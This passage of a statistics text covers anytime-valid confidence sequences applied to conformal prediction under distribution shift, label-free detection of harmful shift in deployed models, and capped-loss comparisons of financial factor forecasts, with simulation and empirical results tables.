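Suppose a forecaster's sets are meant to miss 5% of the time, but they miss 70 times in 1,000 rounds. The one-sided known-range mixture gives a lower limit of 0.026 for the average miss probability, which is too low to show that the average exceeds 5%. The constant-stake method from the section on betting, which also allows the miss probability to drift, gives a higher limit because misses are rare. With γ = 0.43, chosen in advance to suit this sample size, its lower limit is 0.052, so the average miss probability was above the 5% target.

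Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, goes further and uses the confidence sequence to choose the sets. Fang proves that no method can keep the miss probability of every set below the target if the sets are bounded and the data may shift without warning. Whatever interval the forecaster issues, the next outcome could come from a distribution that lies almost entirely outside it. A method can control the running average of the miss probabilities, however, because a single failure of this kind adds at most 1/t to it.

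The confidence sequence must allow the mean to drift, because the miss probability changes when the data shift and, even without a shift, when the method widens or narrows its sets in response to earlier misses. Fang therefore uses three boundaries from Howard and colleagues that follow a changing mean.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, builds each prediction set from recent prediction errors at an adjustable miss level. With a target miss rate a and a learning rate γ, the level rises by γa after a set contains the outcome and falls by γ(1 − a) after a miss. For a = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the number of misses can never exceed 5% of the rounds by more than six. This limit applies to observed misses, and the average miss probability can be higher.

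Let Z_t be the number of misses so far and u_t the height of the confidence boundary. With probability at least 95%, the conditional miss probabilities add up to no more than Z_t + u_t at any time. Fang sets the next level to

a + γ · (a · t − Z_t − u_t − B)

where B is a buffer large enough to absorb the biggest possible one-round increase in Z_t + u_t. This rule keeps Z_t + u_t at or below a · t on every path, so the average miss probability stays at or below a at all times with probability at least 95%.

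When the level falls to zero or below, the method abstains by issuing the whole real line as its set. This set cannot miss, so the miss and its conditional probability are both zero. The confidence sequence skips these rounds because including them would widen the boundary without adding information. With the empirical Bernstein boundary and a 5% target, the method abstains for about the first 310 rounds. Its first bounded set then raises u_t from zero to 14.5, which causes about 290 more abstentions.

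Abstentions still count as rounds in the average. If the method abstains in 16% of the first 4,000 rounds, a 5% limit over all rounds allows its bounded sets to miss with an average probability of almost 6%, which matters to anyone who acts only on those sets.

Fang simulated 500 series of 10,000 rounds each, with shifts after rounds 4,000 and 7,000. The second column of the next table gives the highest average miss probability reached at any time in a series, taking the median over the 500 series. The target was 5%.

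| Method | Highest average miss probability | Abstentions, first 4,000 rounds | Median width, last 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed miss level | 7.9% | 0% | 13.16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 5.9% | 0% | 14.75 |
| Fang, stitched empirical Bernstein | 3.9% | 16% | 15.07 |
| Fang, normal mixture | 3.4% | 15% | 15.42 |
| Fang, known-range stitched | 3.0% | 23% | 15.59 |

The average never exceeded 5% in any series with Fang's method, whichever boundary it used. The empirical Bernstein boundary did best because misses are rare and so have low variance. After the second shift, the sets from this version were only 2% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference.

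Fang also controlled the average over recent rounds, where using a window again had a drawback. With a fixed window of 500 rounds, a 5% target allows 25 expected misses, which is less than the margins at the two ends of the window, so the method kept its guarantee only by abstaining in 96% of rounds. With a window that always covers the latest half of the record, it abstained in 46% of the first 4,000 rounds but only 7% of the last 3,000. Fang recommends windows that grow faster than √t, and fixed windows only when monitoring will end at a known time.

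### Detecting harmful shift without labels

When outcomes, or labels, are available, a 2022 method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas monitors a deployed model's average error. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit for the running error exceeds an upper confidence limit for the error on the original test data by more than a set tolerance. Sometimes the labels arrive too late to be useful. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a patient's diagnosis may take months to confirm.

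Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing errors with the output of a second model, trained to predict how wrong the first will be. They use its predictions only to flag likely large errors, setting the threshold on labelled data so that at most 20% of flags are wrong. In production they track the proportion of flagged cases.

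Suppose the second model flags 10% of the labelled cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 15% of production cases, subtracting the 2% of wrong flags leaves an estimated 13% with large errors, up from 8%. The alarm sounds if this difference exceeds the tolerance and the confidence margins.

The subtraction is valid only if wrong flags have not become more common, on average, since deployment. This is the method's key assumption, and nobody can check it in production without labels. If the new cases only look harder, wrong flags could rise from 2% to 7% and set off the alarm even though the model's errors had not changed. In tests with labels, Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations of the assumption in real data.

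The experiments use a predictably mixed empirical Bernstein sequence, which, like the plug-in interval in the section on betting, requires a constant mean. Its guarantee against false alarms therefore holds when nothing has changed, but not when the flag rate drifts within acceptable limits. One of the sequences that allow the mean to drift would cover both cases.

The main experiments compared this method with a simpler one that puts the predicted errors directly into the Podkopaev-Ramdas test. On four tabular data sets with thousands of artificial shifts, the flag-based method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models predicted the errors poorly, explaining at most about a quarter of their variation.

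Another experiment used American census data from 2014 to 2018. Models were trained on one state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. From round 3,300, they received data from other states and years. The flag-based method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average at round 3,727, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 1%. Missing about half of the harmful shifts is a serious limitation, but the flag-based method used no labels after deployment.

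### Capped losses for return forecasts

Squared errors in forecasts of financial returns have no upper limit. One remedy is to cap them, which gives the score difference between two versions of a forecaster a known range. Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, uses the loss

min{(y − f)²/c, 1}

for a forecast f and a return y. The cap c is nine times the variance of the returns before 2005, so every error above three standard deviations counts the same. Before each outcome, the two forecasts f and g also limit the difference between their losses to at most 2|f − g|/√c. As in the baseball comparison, similar forecasts have a narrow range.

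The study uses daily factor returns, most of which are the return on one group of stocks minus the return on another, such as cheap stocks minus expensive ones. Lee asked whether the past returns of one factor improve forecasts of another. Six factors form 30 ordered pairs, which, with four regions, five model comparisons and four ways of weighting the days, made 2,400 tests. For the normal mixture, a total error probability of 5% was divided equally among them.

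| Period | Median estimated difference, ignoring sign | Median half-width | Intervals that exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2024 | 0.00006 | 0.0032 | 0 of 2,400 |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 0.00016 | 0.0091 | 0 of 2,400 |

These results are weak evidence on whether the factors help, because the test could hardly have detected an effect of the typical size. Lee fixed ρ at 1 in advance. With such a small share of the error, this makes the boundary on the sum of surprises at least √(2 log(2,400/0.05)), or 4.64, however similar the forecasts are. Over the 416 American trading days of the later period, that makes the half-width at least 0.011, about 70 times the typical estimate. The median in the table is lower because Lee also cut each interval back to the range the forecasts alone allow.

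A smaller ρ would have helped. If the losses could differ by at most 0.01 each day, the best ρ would be about 0.0017, giving a half-width of 0.0025, which is still 15 times the typical estimate. The number of comparisons also matters. In one set of simulations where the extra factor did help, an empirical Bernstein sequence detected some benefit in 86 of 100 data sets when the error probability was divided among 33 comparisons, but in only three when it was divided among 2,400.

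Capping also changes what the comparison measures. A forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on ordinary days but much worse in a crash can have a lower capped loss but a higher squared error. When Lee reduced the cap to four ninths of its original size, 357 of the 2,400 estimates for the later period changed sign.

Scoring crash warnings doesn't require capping a squared error. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025; revised in 2026 to include newer data) scores the forecast probability that a factor's return next month will be among its worst 10% by historical standards. It compares a simple model with one that also uses a measure of how far a factor's recent performance has fallen below a fitted decay curve. The score is the logarithmic loss, with probabilities kept at least 10⁻¹² away from 0 and 1. As with the Brier score, given the two forecasts, the difference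 in loss can take only two values. Under logarithmic loss, the distance between those values is the difference between the forecasts' log-odds.

The main comparison averaged 18 series each month, covering six factors in Europe, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region. Positive numbers in the table mean the extra measure made the forecasts worse.

| Period | Model refitted each year? | Change in loss | 95% interval |
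|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2024 (120 months) | No | 0.0070 | −0.030 to 0.062 |
| 2015 to 2024 (120 months) | Yes | 0.0023 | −0.018 to 0.032 |
| January 2025 to August 2026 (20 months) | No | 0.0244 | −0.025 to 0.255 |
| January 2025 to August 2026 (20 months) | Yes | 0.0005 | −0.014 to 0.066 |

The 95% guarantee covers a family of 48 comparisons, and all 48 intervals included zero in every month. The target is also unusual. Lee had already analysed American returns, some of them from after the months being forecast, so the conditional means include information that no forecaster had at the time.

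The limits on the probabilities do little to narrow these intervals, since they still allow a difference in log-odds of about 55. The width depends mainly on how much the two models disagree. When Lee replaced the decay measure with the ratio of a factor's average return to its volatility, the forecasts changed less, and the interval for 2015 to 2024 without refitting narrowed to [−0.011, 0.007]. With the decay measure, it would take roughly 600 years of monthly data for the interval to exclude zero at the observed difference of 0.0070.
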